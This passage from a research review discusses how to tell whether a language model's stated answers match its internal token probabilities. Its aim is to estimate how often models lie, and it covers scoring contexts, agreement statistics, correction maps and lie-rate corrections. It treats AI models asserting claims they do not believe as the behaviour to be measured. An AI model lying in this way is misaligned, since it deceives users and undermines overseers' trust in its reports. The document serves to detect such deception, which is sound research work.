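If a model reasons before it answers, the researcher can read the answer's probability after the reasoning, as Ahnert and colleagues do for their reasoning models. Like a closed model's logprobs, this probability is conditional on a single chain of reasoning r. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step in *Mind the Gap*, its accuracy rose from 63.9% to 70.1%, but its calibration error also rose, from 0.5 to 3.75 percentage points. The reasoning may have pushed the probabilities too close to 0 or 1,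 though the calibration error alone doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

A better reference averages over several chains. The researcher generates K of them, reads the probability after each and computes

R = (1/K) Σ_k F("True" | r_k)

If seven of ten chains end with a reading of 0.99 and three with 0.02, their average, R, is 0.70. A single chain would have indicated near certainty that the statement was true or that it was false. When the model always goes on to write "True" or "False", R estimates the same quantity as the sampled frequency, usually with less random error. The reduction in error is largest when the individual readings are moderate, and if they are all close to 0 or 1, counting the answers works just as well. The average is also the right comparison for a closed model that reasons.

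### The same answer in different contexts

The token probability of a fixed answer can change greatly with the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested this on five open-weight chat models from the Llama, Mistral, Ministral and Qwen families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered short questions from four datasets covering trivia, science, common misconceptions and MMLU subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset had 734 to 1,155 questions.

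Each model first wrote its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang kept the guess, the stated probability and the grade (right or wrong) fixed, then computed the length-normalized probability of the guess in three contexts. In the "bare" context, the user's turn contained the question and "Answer:", and the model's turn started with the guess. The second context moved "Answer:" to the start of the model's turn. The third was the original context, where the user's turn asked for a guess and a probability and the model's turn started with "Guess:".

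They evaluated the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 by chance. When the original context replaced the bare one, the token score's AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, from an average of 0.568 to 0.757. The stated probability's average stayed at 0.702 because nothing about it had changed. A researcher who used the bare context would therefore conclude that stated probabilities identify correct answers better than the token score does, but would usually conclude the opposite with the original context. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, the rise shows that the context changed which answers the model seemed surer of.

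The mean token score changed even more, rising from 0.149 to 0.732. It had been below the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations and was now above it in all 20. The score with the lower calibration error switched in 8 combinations. In a separate count, the switch in AUROC was statistically clear in 8 combinations.

Kim and Kang compared both scores with correctness, not with each other, but their averages show how much the agreement between the scores must have changed with the context. The models stated an average probability of 0.913 for their correct answers and 0.813 for their wrong ones, so the overall average was probably between those values. It would then exceed the mean token score by 0.66 to 0.76 in the bare context and by only 0.08 to 0.18 in the original one. The same stated probabilities could therefore look like a very poor measure of belief or a fairly good one, depending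 on the context used for the token score.

To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Kim and Kang combined four prompts in the user's turn with two openings of the model's turn.

| Prompt in the user's turn | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean score after "Answer:" | Mean score after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Request for a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
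| Full prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

Asking for a short guess caused the largest change. Also asking for a probability barely affected AUROC after "Guess:", though it raised the mean score. The exact contribution of each part depends on the order in which one adds them.

A likely explanation is that chat models tend to answer a plain question in a full sentence. The probability of a bare "Saturn" then reflects the model's style as well as its belief, and asking for a short answer removes much of the style effect. Consistent with this, the context mattered less for the base versions of the models, which had no instruction tuning, and on multiple-choice questions where every prompt called for a letter. On those questions, AUROC shifted by only 0.043 on average, although calibration still changed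 considerably for one Qwen model. A true-or-false prompt that calls for one word may be similarly stable. Size doesn't seem to remove the problem, since models with up to 72 billion parameters showed shifts at least as large as those in the main five.

Part of the rise occurs simply because a model tends to give a high probability to words it generated in the same context. Kim and Kang used the request for a short guess to collect a second answer to each question. The two answers had almost the same average score in the bare context, but in the original context, the answer written there scored 0.187 higher. This makes L a poor measure for studying lies. A claim that a model made in a tourist advertisement would tend to score lower under a neutral prompt simply because the model wrote it elsewhere. F and P(True) avoid this problem by having the model judge the claim. However, Sanz-Guerrero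 and colleagues found that P(True) is biased in another way, because it rises when the claim appears in the model's turn.

The results also limit what a correction map can do. Kim and Kang fitted functions that estimate the chance that an answer is correct from its token scores, then applied each function to scores from the other context. They measured error with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. With isotonic regression, a common method, the error was 0.170 to 0.196 when they fitted the function in the same context, and 0.124 to 0.149 higher when they fitted it in the other. A map from stated probabilities to token probabilities would have the same problem, because it can estimate only the reading the researcher fitted it to.

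Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist for anyone who compares the two kinds of score:

| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Generating prompt | The prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer |
| Scored answer | That the token score and the grade both refer to the model's own answer |
| Scoring context | The full prompt, including the chat format, and where the answer starts |
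| Combining tokens | First token only, geometric mean or another rule |
| Correctness rule | How the researcher grades answers, and the answer format |
| Metrics | A ranking measure such as AUROC as well as calibration error |
| Calibration estimator | The method and the bins |
| Uncertainty | Paired intervals for the difference between the two scores |
| Supplied answers | The source and exact wording of any answer the model rates |

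The second item guards against the easy mistake of scoring the dataset's correct answer in place of the model's guess. When Kim and Kang made that substitution, the mean score in the original context dropped by 0.458. The last item matters because wording affects stated probabilities too. On trivia questions, switching between two accepted forms of a correct answer changed the stated probability by 0.114 on average.

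A study of agreement needs most of the items on this list, but not the correctness rule or the calibration estimator, because agreement doesn't depend on whether the model is right. Kim and Kang tested only short English answers with no reasoning beforehand, so the size of the effect in other settings is uncertain.

### Which evidence should come first?

The case for starting from token probabilities is that they contain more information than a written answer and researchers can compute them without sampling error. They also show alternatives that a single answer hides. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* describes cases in which a model's most likely first token begins a wrong answer while tokens that could begin a correct one have a total probability of at least 0.2. A stated probability is itself randomly sampled, and Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence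 to large language models* that a single one can't directly reveal a degree of belief, because the model could have written a different number.

Both 2024 studies of first tokens reach the opposite conclusion and recommend examining the written answer. Users see the text, and a researcher who looks only at option letters can miss a refusal or a qualification. For example, Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, yet the first-token method still assigned it answers.

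Keeling and Street doubt that either token probabilities or repeated answers are reliable evidence of a model's degrees of belief. A probability of 0.75 on "True" is, strictly, the probability that a certain token comes next. It isn't obvious how to convert that into a degree of belief in a proposition, which many different sentences can express. The frequencies of repeated answers depend on sampling settings that the user chooses. Keeling and Street suggest that sampling from the whole vocabulary at temperature 1 would avoid that distortion, but they see no established reason why the resulting frequencies should track belief. They think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, and also possible that current methods generally get them wrong.

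This last objection is hard to answer, but it isn't a reason to prefer text over token probabilities. For a one-word answer without reasoning, at a temperature of 1, the sampled frequency is an estimate of the token probability. The mismatches from 2024 arose because the researchers read the probabilities of option letters at a point where the model wasn't giving its answer. They don't show that token probabilities contradict text in general, since the model in those studies always wrote its most likely next token, and so the probabilities along its actual reply could not conflict with the reply. The more serious conflict is between a stated probability and the other two measures, since the number a model writes can differ from how often it gives the answer.

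A study of lying has to use the written answer as its main evidence of what the model asserted. For what the model believes, a token probability under a neutral prompt seems the better reference, provided that the model would actually write the answer being measured. With a true-or-false statement, that means asking for one word, adding up the probabilities of each answer's different spellings, and checking that "True" and "False" together have most of the probability. If the closed model will reason before answering, it also means averaging over chains of reasoning. The researcher can then use a sample of written answers from the same open-weight model to confirm that the probabilities came from the right tokens.

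The researcher should settle these choices before checking how well the text-only measure agrees with the reference. Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral and that the choice should follow the intended use. Across their three contexts and two ways of combining tokens, the difference in calibration error between stated and token scores varied by 0.336 on average, enough for a researcher who chose afterwards to pick a reference that makes the text-only measure look better. A second reading, such as P(True) with the claim in the user's turn, also seems wise. If the two readings disagree about whether the model believes a statement, the text's agreement with one of them can't establish whether the model believes it.

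## How is agreement tested, and how does disagreement distort a measured lie rate?

After choosing a reference reading, the researcher gets two numbers for each statement put to an open-weight model, one from the tokens and one from the text. The researcher then needs to know how closely these numbers match, how closely they would match on a model outside the test, and how much the remaining error could change the share of answers counted as lies.

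### Agreement and calibration

Calibration compares a measure with the facts, while agreement compares it with the model's own token probabilities. A measure can do as well as any other on the facts and still agree poorly with those probabilities, as Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) found for machine translation in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*. They took translations by two open-weight models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, in which people had marked the errors. They then asked each model how confident it was in each word, without telling it that the translation was its own. Llama's stated scores found errors slightly better than its token probabilities did, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.16 against 0.12. But the rank correlation between its stated scores and token probabilities was only 0.16, and the correlation never exceeded 0.18 for either model,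 in any of five languages or with any of five ways of asking.

Some of this mismatch arises because the model splits token probability between synonyms that would both be good translations, even if it represents both as correct. A true-or-false question mostly avoids this problem, so agreement could be better there.

Two measures of confidence can also agree when models are often wrong. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with the rescaled probability of the chosen option in 30 open-weight models. The two measures agreed unusually well on a task about humorous misspellings of names, although the models often answered incorrectly. Both measures may have depended on how familiar a name looked.

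For a study of lying, agreement matters more than calibration. A text-only measure that followed the facts perfectly would give the Great Wall claim a score near 0 even for the model with a token reading of 0.84, and the researcher would mistake that model's honest error for a lie.

### Statistics for one model

To compute Spearman's rank correlation, the researcher ranks the statements by each measure. If d_i is the difference between the two ranks of statement i, and there are n statements, then

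ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

This formula is exact only when no two statements tie, and stated probabilities often do. In the translation study, every numerical score from both models was a multiple of 0.1. When there are ties, the researcher should give the tied statements their average rank and compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks.

Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores, so the researcher also needs a measure of distance. A convenient scale is the *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at a probability of 0.5. It shows the difference between probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998, which look almost the same even though the odds rise from 49 to 1 to 499 to 1. It is also easy to compute from tokens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) points out that the log-odds between two answers are the difference between their logprobs, because the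 part of the softmax that depends on the rest of the vocabulary cancels.

For the Great Wall claim, the token log-odds are ln(0.80 / 0.15) ≈ 1.67. A stated 90% has log-odds of ln 9 ≈ 2.20, which is about 0.5 higher. Averaging such differences over all statements gives the *mean difference in log-odds*. A reply of "100%" has infinite log-odds, so it has to be capped. A cap of 99% gives 4.60 and a cap of 99.9% gives 6.91, so the researcher should choose the cap before seeing the results.

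The table shows why one statistic isn't enough. All its numbers are constructed.

| Statement | Token probability | Text measure A | Text measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Rank correlation with tokens | | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Mean difference in log-odds | | 1.37 | 0.00 |

Measure A ranks the statements correctly, but its scores are always too high. The scores from Measure B are correct on average but nearly useless for judging any single statement.

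The mean difference can also be zero when a model consistently exaggerates. In another constructed case, a model states 90% for claims with a token probability of 0.80 and 10% for claims with a token probability of 0.20. The differences in log-odds are +0.81 and −0.81, which cancel if the two kinds of claim are equally common. Reporting separate means for claims with token probabilities above and below 0.5 is safer.

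Correlation can improve while agreement in value gets worse. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model's stated confidence was more spread out, it correlated better with the token probabilities but was further from them in value.

### Correction maps

A correction map can remove errors that follow a pattern. A simple one is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds(reference) = a + b × log-odds(text)

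The constant a shifts every score, and b stretches or shrinks them. For a model whose text scores are always 0.8 too high, a is −0.8 and b is 1. For the model that turns 0.80 into 90% and 0.20 into 10%, a is 0 and b is about 0.63. Isotonic regression is more flexible, since it fits any curve that never goes down, but it needs more data. Either method could repair measure A in the table but could do little for measure B, because both methods preserve the order of the scores and measure B has the order wrong.

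The researcher has to test the map on questions that were not used to fit it. Kim and Kang used five-fold cross-validation to test their maps from token scores to correctness. They divided the questions into five parts, fitted the map on four and tested it on the fifth, then rotated until each part had served as the test. They repeated this with ten random divisions. In a study of agreement, different wordings of one claim should stay in the same part, or the map will be tested on questions nearly identical to those used to fit it.

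The error on held-out questions needs a baseline. The simplest is to predict the model's average token reading for every statement. If the map's error isn't lower than the baseline's, the text adds no information about individual statements, even if the error is small.

A flexible map may also transfer poorly to another scoring context. Kim and Kang tested isotonic maps, which did worse when transferred, and Platt scaling, a two-parameter method similar to the straight line above. When maps were moved from the bare context to the original one, Platt scaling added only a third as much error as the isotonic method. In the other direction, the two methods did about equally badly, so using a simpler map only partly protects against this problem.

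### How much correlation noise allows

Random variation between replies lowers the correlation even when a model's average reply matches its token probability perfectly. The highest correlation to expect is roughly

r_max = sqrt(R_text × R_reference)

where R is a measure's *reliability*, the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between statements. A token reading taken without reasoning has no sampling noise, so its reliability is 1.

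In a constructed example, the model's average stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15 across statements, and single replies vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.10, about what *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* reported. The reliability of one reply is then 0.15² / (0.15² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.69, so the correlation can't be expected to exceed √0.69 ≈ 0.83. Averaging 25 replies raises the limit to 0.99. An observed correlation of 0.75 therefore indicates much better agreement if it comes from single replies than if it comes from averages of 25.

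To estimate the reliability of the text scores, the researcher can collect them all twice and correlate the two sets. Chlenski and colleagues did something similar when they compared how deleting a sentence from the prompt changed the log-odds of different models. The median r² (the squared correlation) between models was 0.451. Repeating the measurement five times showed that noise would allow an r² of up to 0.913 or higher, so noise could explain little of the disagreement. When they shuffled the data to remove any real match, r² was still 0.175, so a value of 0.17 might look like weak agreement even where there is none.

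A narrow range of scores has a similar effect. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models guessed which of several answers a teenager had written. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence had a mean of 88 and a standard deviation of only 5.2 points, and its correlation with correctness was indistinguishable from zero. With so little variation, a strong correlation was hardly possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro's range was about as narrow, but its confidence was significantly *lower* when it was right than when it was wrong, which a narrow range doesn't explain.

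### Why averages can agree while single questions do not

Zhang and colleagues averaged stated confidence and token probability over all the questions in each combination of model, task and prompt. Across combinations, the two averages had a correlation of 0.48. When they instead correlated the two measures question by question within each combination, the average correlation was 0.135.

The first number is higher largely because instruction-tuned models tended to average higher on both measures than base models did. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between averages was about zero. Pooling several models can inflate the correlation in any study, because models differ in how confident they usually sound. In the study of teenage writing, the models' average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88, and stated confidence predicted which model had produced an answer much better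 than it predicted whether the answer was right.

Mixing questions that have different correct answers can also inflate a correlation. Chlenski and colleagues compared the token log-odds of eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. The median r² between two models was 0.718 across all questions, but 0.498 among those whose answer was "True" and 0.407 among those whose answer was "False". When they kept only the questions that both models got right, these last two figures fell to 0.214 and 0.197. The questions form two clusters, one where most models lean towards "True" and one where most lean towards "False", and much of the overall correlation comes from the distance between the clusters. Keeping only right answers also narrows the range of scores, so 0.214 and 0.197 somewhat understate how well the models agree.

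These comparisons used token probabilities from different models, but text and tokens from a single model could easily show the same pattern, because both tend to match the right answer. It makes sense to compute agreement separately for true and false statements. The most informative statements are those where the token reading contradicts the facts, because a measure of the model's belief and a measure of the truth should give different answers there. A text-only measure that agrees with the tokens everywhere except on these statements will label honest errors as lies.

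### Comparing a model's text with another model's tokens

Even if a model's stated probabilities correlate well with its token probabilities on single questions, they may not reveal anything specific to that model. If a Llama model's stated probabilities match a Qwen model's token probabilities as well as they match the Llama model's own, they may reflect only what both models learned from similar training text.

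Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a control for this. In one experiment, they used pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which was grammatical, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities of the two sentences. For the prompted measure, they asked the model which sentence was better, "1" or "2", and took the difference between the log probabilities of those answers, averaged over both orders of presentation. The prompted measure still relied on token probabilities, but a study of text-only measures could use the same design with probabilities that the model states in its answer.

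They then correlated the prompted preferences of model A with the direct preferences of model B, for every pairing of 21 open-weight models, including each model with itself. A higher correlation when A and B are the same model isn't enough, since a model is also more similar to itself than to any other. They had to separate self-knowledge from similarity. In simplified form, the regression is

r(text_A, token_B) = β_0 + β_1 × r(token_A, token_B) + β_2 × same(A, B)

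where same(A, B) is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. β_1 captures the effect of similarity. A positive β_2 means that a model's text matches its own probabilities better than similarity alone would predict. The most demanding comparisons were between versions of OLMo trained from different random starting points, which are almost twins. Song and colleagues also restricted this analysis to the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because a question that every model answers the same way can't reveal self-knowledge. They found no such advantage, although, as *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) points out, that conclusion rests on null results.

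A measure that fails this control can still be useful for facts that most models know. It is least trustworthy for false beliefs that only one model holds, which are the beliefs a study of lying most needs to identify.

### From the tested models to a new one

So far the comparison has been within models the researcher can open. To say anything about a new model, the researcher has to treat each *model* as one observation. Asking a Llama model a thousand more questions will make the mean difference for that model more precise, but it won't show how much the next model will differ from it.

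A good test of the correction map is to leave out one model family at a time, fit the map on the others and measure its error on the family left out. Leaving out single models is too easy a test, because a model's relatives stay in the data and often share its mistakes. *M-GATE* (2026) gives evidence of this from a grammar benchmark whose questions were selected using the mistakes of a panel of five models. When each family was scored only on questions whose selection hadn't depended on it, Meta's models gained 0.12 on a score where 1 is perfect, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. The gains remained when the analysis left out the panel members themselves, so their relatives apparently shared their weaknesses.

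Results from some model families can also fail to hold for others without warning. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) used 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google to select a fixed set of test questions, then used those questions to rank three models from other families. The ranking was perfect in five cases but roughly reversed on both metrics from TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and nothing in the results indicated a problem.

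*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) is closer to the present problem because it estimates a hidden property of closed models, their number of parameters, from their answers to factual questions. It fits the relationship between answers and size on 93 open models. When each model was left out of the fit in turn, half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, but a 90% prediction interval had to extend by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. The worst overestimate put a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model at about 490 billion, which the paper links to heavy post-training. The error can therefore be small on typical models and very large on an unusual one, and an interval for a new model has to allow for that.

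Suppose the researcher has measured the mean difference in log-odds for k models. Let m be the average of those k differences and s their standard deviation. If the differences are normally distributed, the 95% *prediction interval* for the next model is

m ± t · s · sqrt(1 + 1/k)

where t is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new model's own deviation from the average, and the 1/k allows for error in the estimated average.

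Here is a constructed example. In six open models, the text log-odds exceed the token log-odds by 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For k = 6, t is 2.57, so the interval for a seventh model is

0.8 ± 2.57 × 0.5 × sqrt(1 + 1/6) = 0.8 ± 1.39

or −0.59 to 2.19. A stated 90% has log-odds of 2.20. Subtracting the average difference gives a corrected estimate of about 80%, but subtracting the two ends of the interval gives anything between about 50% and 94%. The seventh model's "90%" could mean that it is fairly sure or that it has no idea.

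The confidence interval for the average over all models of this kind is 0.28 to 1.32, which would put the stated 90% between 71% and 87%. That interval is too narrow for any one model.

Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty in some ways. Statisticians who combine medical studies use nearly the same formula to predict the result of a new study, but with k − 2 degrees of freedom. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this as an ad hoc allowance for uncertainty about the spread between studies. In the constructed example, it would widen the range for a stated 90% to 47–95%. The spread is also hard to estimate from so few models. With six, an estimated standard deviation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.31 to 1.23. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends also reporting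 a confidence interval for the spread, because the prediction interval doesn't show this uncertainty.

The uncertainty is greater if models from the same family behave alike. If the six models were three families of two, it would be sounder to average within families and set k to 3. With the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from −1.68 to 3.28, and a stated 90% could correspond to anything from 25% to 98%. A seventh model from a new family would therefore help much more than another Llama model.

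All of this assumes that the new model can be treated as a draw from the same population as the tested ones. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* describes this condition for medical studies as "new but similar". A closed model may not meet the condition if its training differs from that of every open model in the sample, and no formula can correct for that difference.

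### From errors in belief to errors in the lie rate

In the simplest design, the researcher flags an answer as a lie when the text-only measure puts the model's belief in its own claim below 50%. An error in the measure changes whether an answer is flagged only if it moves the measured belief across 50%.

If the text overstates belief by 0.8 in log-odds, a claim with a token probability of 0.35 gets a text score of about 0.55, and the researcher misses a lie. If the new model is at the bottom of the interval, with a difference of −0.59, a claim with a token probability of 0.60 gets a score of about 0.45, and the researcher flags an honest answer. These numbers are also constructed. Claims near the cutoff are most at risk, so error rates measured on a test full of clear-cut beliefs will be too low.

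Sensitivity and specificity summarize how accurately the researcher flags lies. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of lies that the researcher flags, and *specificity* (Sp) is the share of honest answers that the researcher doesn't flag. On open models, the researcher can estimate both by using the reference reading to decide which answers are lies, though any errors in that reading will affect the estimates.

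The flagged answers consist of detected lies and falsely flagged honest answers:

observed rate = Se × true rate + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which comes from studies of disease rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models that grade other models' answers.

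Suppose the researcher flags 14% of a closed model's answers. The table gives the estimated share of real lies for several error rates. All the numbers are hypothetical.

| Specificity | True rate if Se = 0.90 | True rate if Se = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| 0.90 | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.86 | 0% | 0% |

A drop in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the estimated lie rate by more than half, while a drop in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 changes it much less, because most answers are honest. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90 and the true lie rate is 5%, 1,000 answers contain 50 lies and 950 honest answers. The researcher flags 45 of the lies and 95 of the honest answers, so about two thirds of the flagged answers are honest. At a specificity of 0.86, false flags alone would account for the full measured rate of 14%, and at any lower specificity the formula gives a negative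 lie rate.

So the correction works poorly when lies are rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a language model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports. Only about one in a thousand reports contains one, so even a very accurate classifier would flag more reports wrongly than correctly. The study therefore applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports, about 78% of which are real cases. A study of lying could likewise focus on prompts that give the model a strong reason to lie, but the result would describe only those prompts.

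Low sensitivity creates a different problem, because a low observed rate may then be weak evidence of the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that detected about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in a customer-service system and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The correction can't recover a true rate from zero flags. The paper also warns against combining rates measured in different units. A sensitivity estimated per conversation doesn't apply to a lie rate measured per answer.

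*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the formula becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small. When Se + Sp equals 1, the researcher flags lies and honest answers at the same rate, so the flags carry no information about which answers are lies.

The error rates are themselves estimates, so the final interval should include their uncertainty. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated sensitivity from 70 cases and specificity from 94, then repeated the whole calculation 10,000 times with randomly redrawn data and error rates. In the constructed example, if the specificity of 0.95 came from 100 honest answers, its 95% interval would be roughly 0.91 to 0.99. That uncertainty alone would put the true lie rate anywhere from about 6% to 15%.

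This calculation still assumes that the error rates measured on open models hold for the closed one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* states a similar assumption for automated judges, whose error rates can be reused only if they stay the same when the judge grades a new model. The assumption is easier to accept for a judge because the judge is the same program whichever model it grades. With a text-only belief measure, the closed model produces its own scores, so a new model is in effect also a new judge. A more cautious approach is to compute Se and Sp separately for each open family, correct the closed model's rate with each pair, and report the range of results.

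## How closely do text-only measures match token probabilities on open models?

On open-weight models, sampled answers follow the token probabilities closely, at least when averaged over many statements. Stated probabilities follow them much less closely. They are far too high on hard questions, and on single questions they often barely correlate with the token probabilities.

### Sampled answers

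The best match comes from *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (2026), a study with a different main subject. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on synthetic documents that describe an invented company and its AI model as real, to test whether this also made the models believe in other things that don't exist, such as Hogwarts. They compared training the finished chat model directly with "grafting", which trains the model as it was before post-training and adds the resulting parameter changes to the chat model.

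To measure belief from token probabilities, the researchers gave the models questions such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and computed the probabilities of the endings "real." and "fictional." They normalized each probability for length, rescaled the two to sum to 1, and averaged the results over seven wordings and several sets of background instructions.

The researchers were concerned that these endings might be unlikely replies. The two answers together had a median probability below 0.05 for four of the seven wordings on Qwen and five on Llama. So the researchers also sampled eight continuations for each combination of name, wording and instructions, at a temperature of 0.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each reply asserted that the thing exists, denied it or did neither. The test covered 40 real names, 40 from fiction, 40 that the researchers had made up and the 5 that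 the documents were about.

Across 72 data points, the two measures had a Pearson correlation of 0.974, with a bootstrap interval of 0.961 to 0.985. Each point is the average for one class of names in one version of one model at one stage of training. Here are some of the averages from the first stage, as the percentage belief that the named things are real.

| Model | Training on the documents | Names | Token reading | Sampled answers |
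|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | Real | 91.3 | 99.7 |
| Qwen | None | Fictional | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen | Direct | Fictional | 52.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen | Direct | Made-up | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| Llama | Direct | Fictional | 44.8 | 17.6 |
| Llama | Grafted | Made-up | 27.5 | 5.2 |

The measures mostly agree on which groups a model believes in more, but not on how much it believes in them. The sampled average was higher than the token reading in all 18 groups of real names and lower in all 18 groups of fictional names. Across the fictional groups, the token reading averaged about 21% and the sampled answers about 7%. In a study that uses 50% as its cutoff, the directly trained Qwen model would on average count as slightly believing in fictional things by the token reading, but not by its sampled answers.

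Part of the difference probably comes from length normalization. Each ending includes a full stop, so it has at least two tokens, and taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities pulls the result towards 50%. Suppose "real." has a probability of 0.01 and "fictional." has 0.09. The model would choose "real." in 10% of the cases where it writes one of them, but the normalized scores are 0.1 and 0.3, which gives 25%. Sampling at temperature 0.8 adds a smaller difference in the same direction, lowering the 10% to about 6%. These two effects are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because they mainly move sampled answers further from 50% than the token reading, whereas the Qwen average for fictional names moved across 50%.

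The sampled result also depends on how unclear replies are counted. Nutter and colleagues discarded replies that neither asserted nor denied existence, which left only 32% of the directly trained Llama model's replies about made-up names. That model's belief in made-up names was 44 percentage points higher than the grafted model's when measured by token probabilities. When measured by sampled answers, the difference was 60 points with unclear replies discarded, 44 with them counted as denials, and 25 with each counted as half a belief. The direction never changed, but the size of the difference depended heavily on this scoring choice, which has nothing to do with what the models believe.

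The correlation of 0.974 also doesn't show how well the two measures agree on a single name, because averaging hides errors on individual names. If the measures differed by a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points on each name, the error in an average over 40 names would be only about 3 points. Some, but not all, of the correlation comes from the gap between real and fictional names, since the published averages for the 18 fictional groups alone have a correlation of about 0.94. There are also fewer than 72 independent comparisons, because 24 of the points come from the unmodified models, whose token readings are almost identical at all three stages.

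The best evidence for single items is still the test on OLMo-7B, which reached a rank correlation of 0.92 but used ordinary text and a model without post-training. Neither study measured agreement on single factual statements in a chat model. There is good reason to expect agreement for one-word answers without reasoning at a temperature of 1, because the frequency of an answer across samples then directly estimates its token probability. If the two differ by more than sampling error here, the researcher has probably made a mistake in the prompt, the spelling of the answers or the sampling settings.

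### Stated probabilities on hard and easy questions

A model's stated probabilities are not guaranteed to match its token probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited 15 open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and drew their main conclusions about confidence from five instruction-tuned ones. They used five benchmarks with five prompt versions each, and asked 500 questions for every combination of model, benchmark and prompt. The token measure was the first-token probability of the chosen answer, rescaled so that the probabilities of the valid answers summed to 1. For the text measure, they sent a second prompt asking for a probability between 0 and 1.

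The gap was largest on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. Averaged over the usable prompts, the models' stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token probabilities on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
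|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.157 | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.294 | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.275 | 0.125 | 0.707 |

Since the models were overconfident, adding the stated calibration error to the accuracy gives a rough average for stated confidence. This average was about 85% for Llama and 98% for Mistral, although both chose the wrong option on more than 70% of the questions. Stated confidence was still higher than both accuracy and token probability for every model when Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one wording. Rescaling doesn't explain the gap either, because without it the token probabilities would be lower and the gap larger.

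On the four easier benchmarks, which covered film reviews, news topics, inference between sentences and school science, the pattern mostly disappeared, and the difference between the two calibration errors was usually near zero or negative. This is probably because these models state high confidence almost regardless of the question. Their stated confidence looks accurate when the token probability is also high, but badly wrong when the model is unsure.

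This is a problem for a correction map, because a map fitted on easy questions, where a stated 95% might go with a token probability of about 0.95, will leave the 95% almost unchanged. On questions like those in MMLU-Pro, the corrected scores would be too high by tens of percentage points, even for the same model. The questions used to fit the map should be about as difficult for the open models as the study's own questions are for the closed one. The researcher can check this by comparing the open models' accuracy on the first set with the closed model's accuracy on the second, though accuracy is only a rough guide to how unsure a model is.

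### Answers without a usable number

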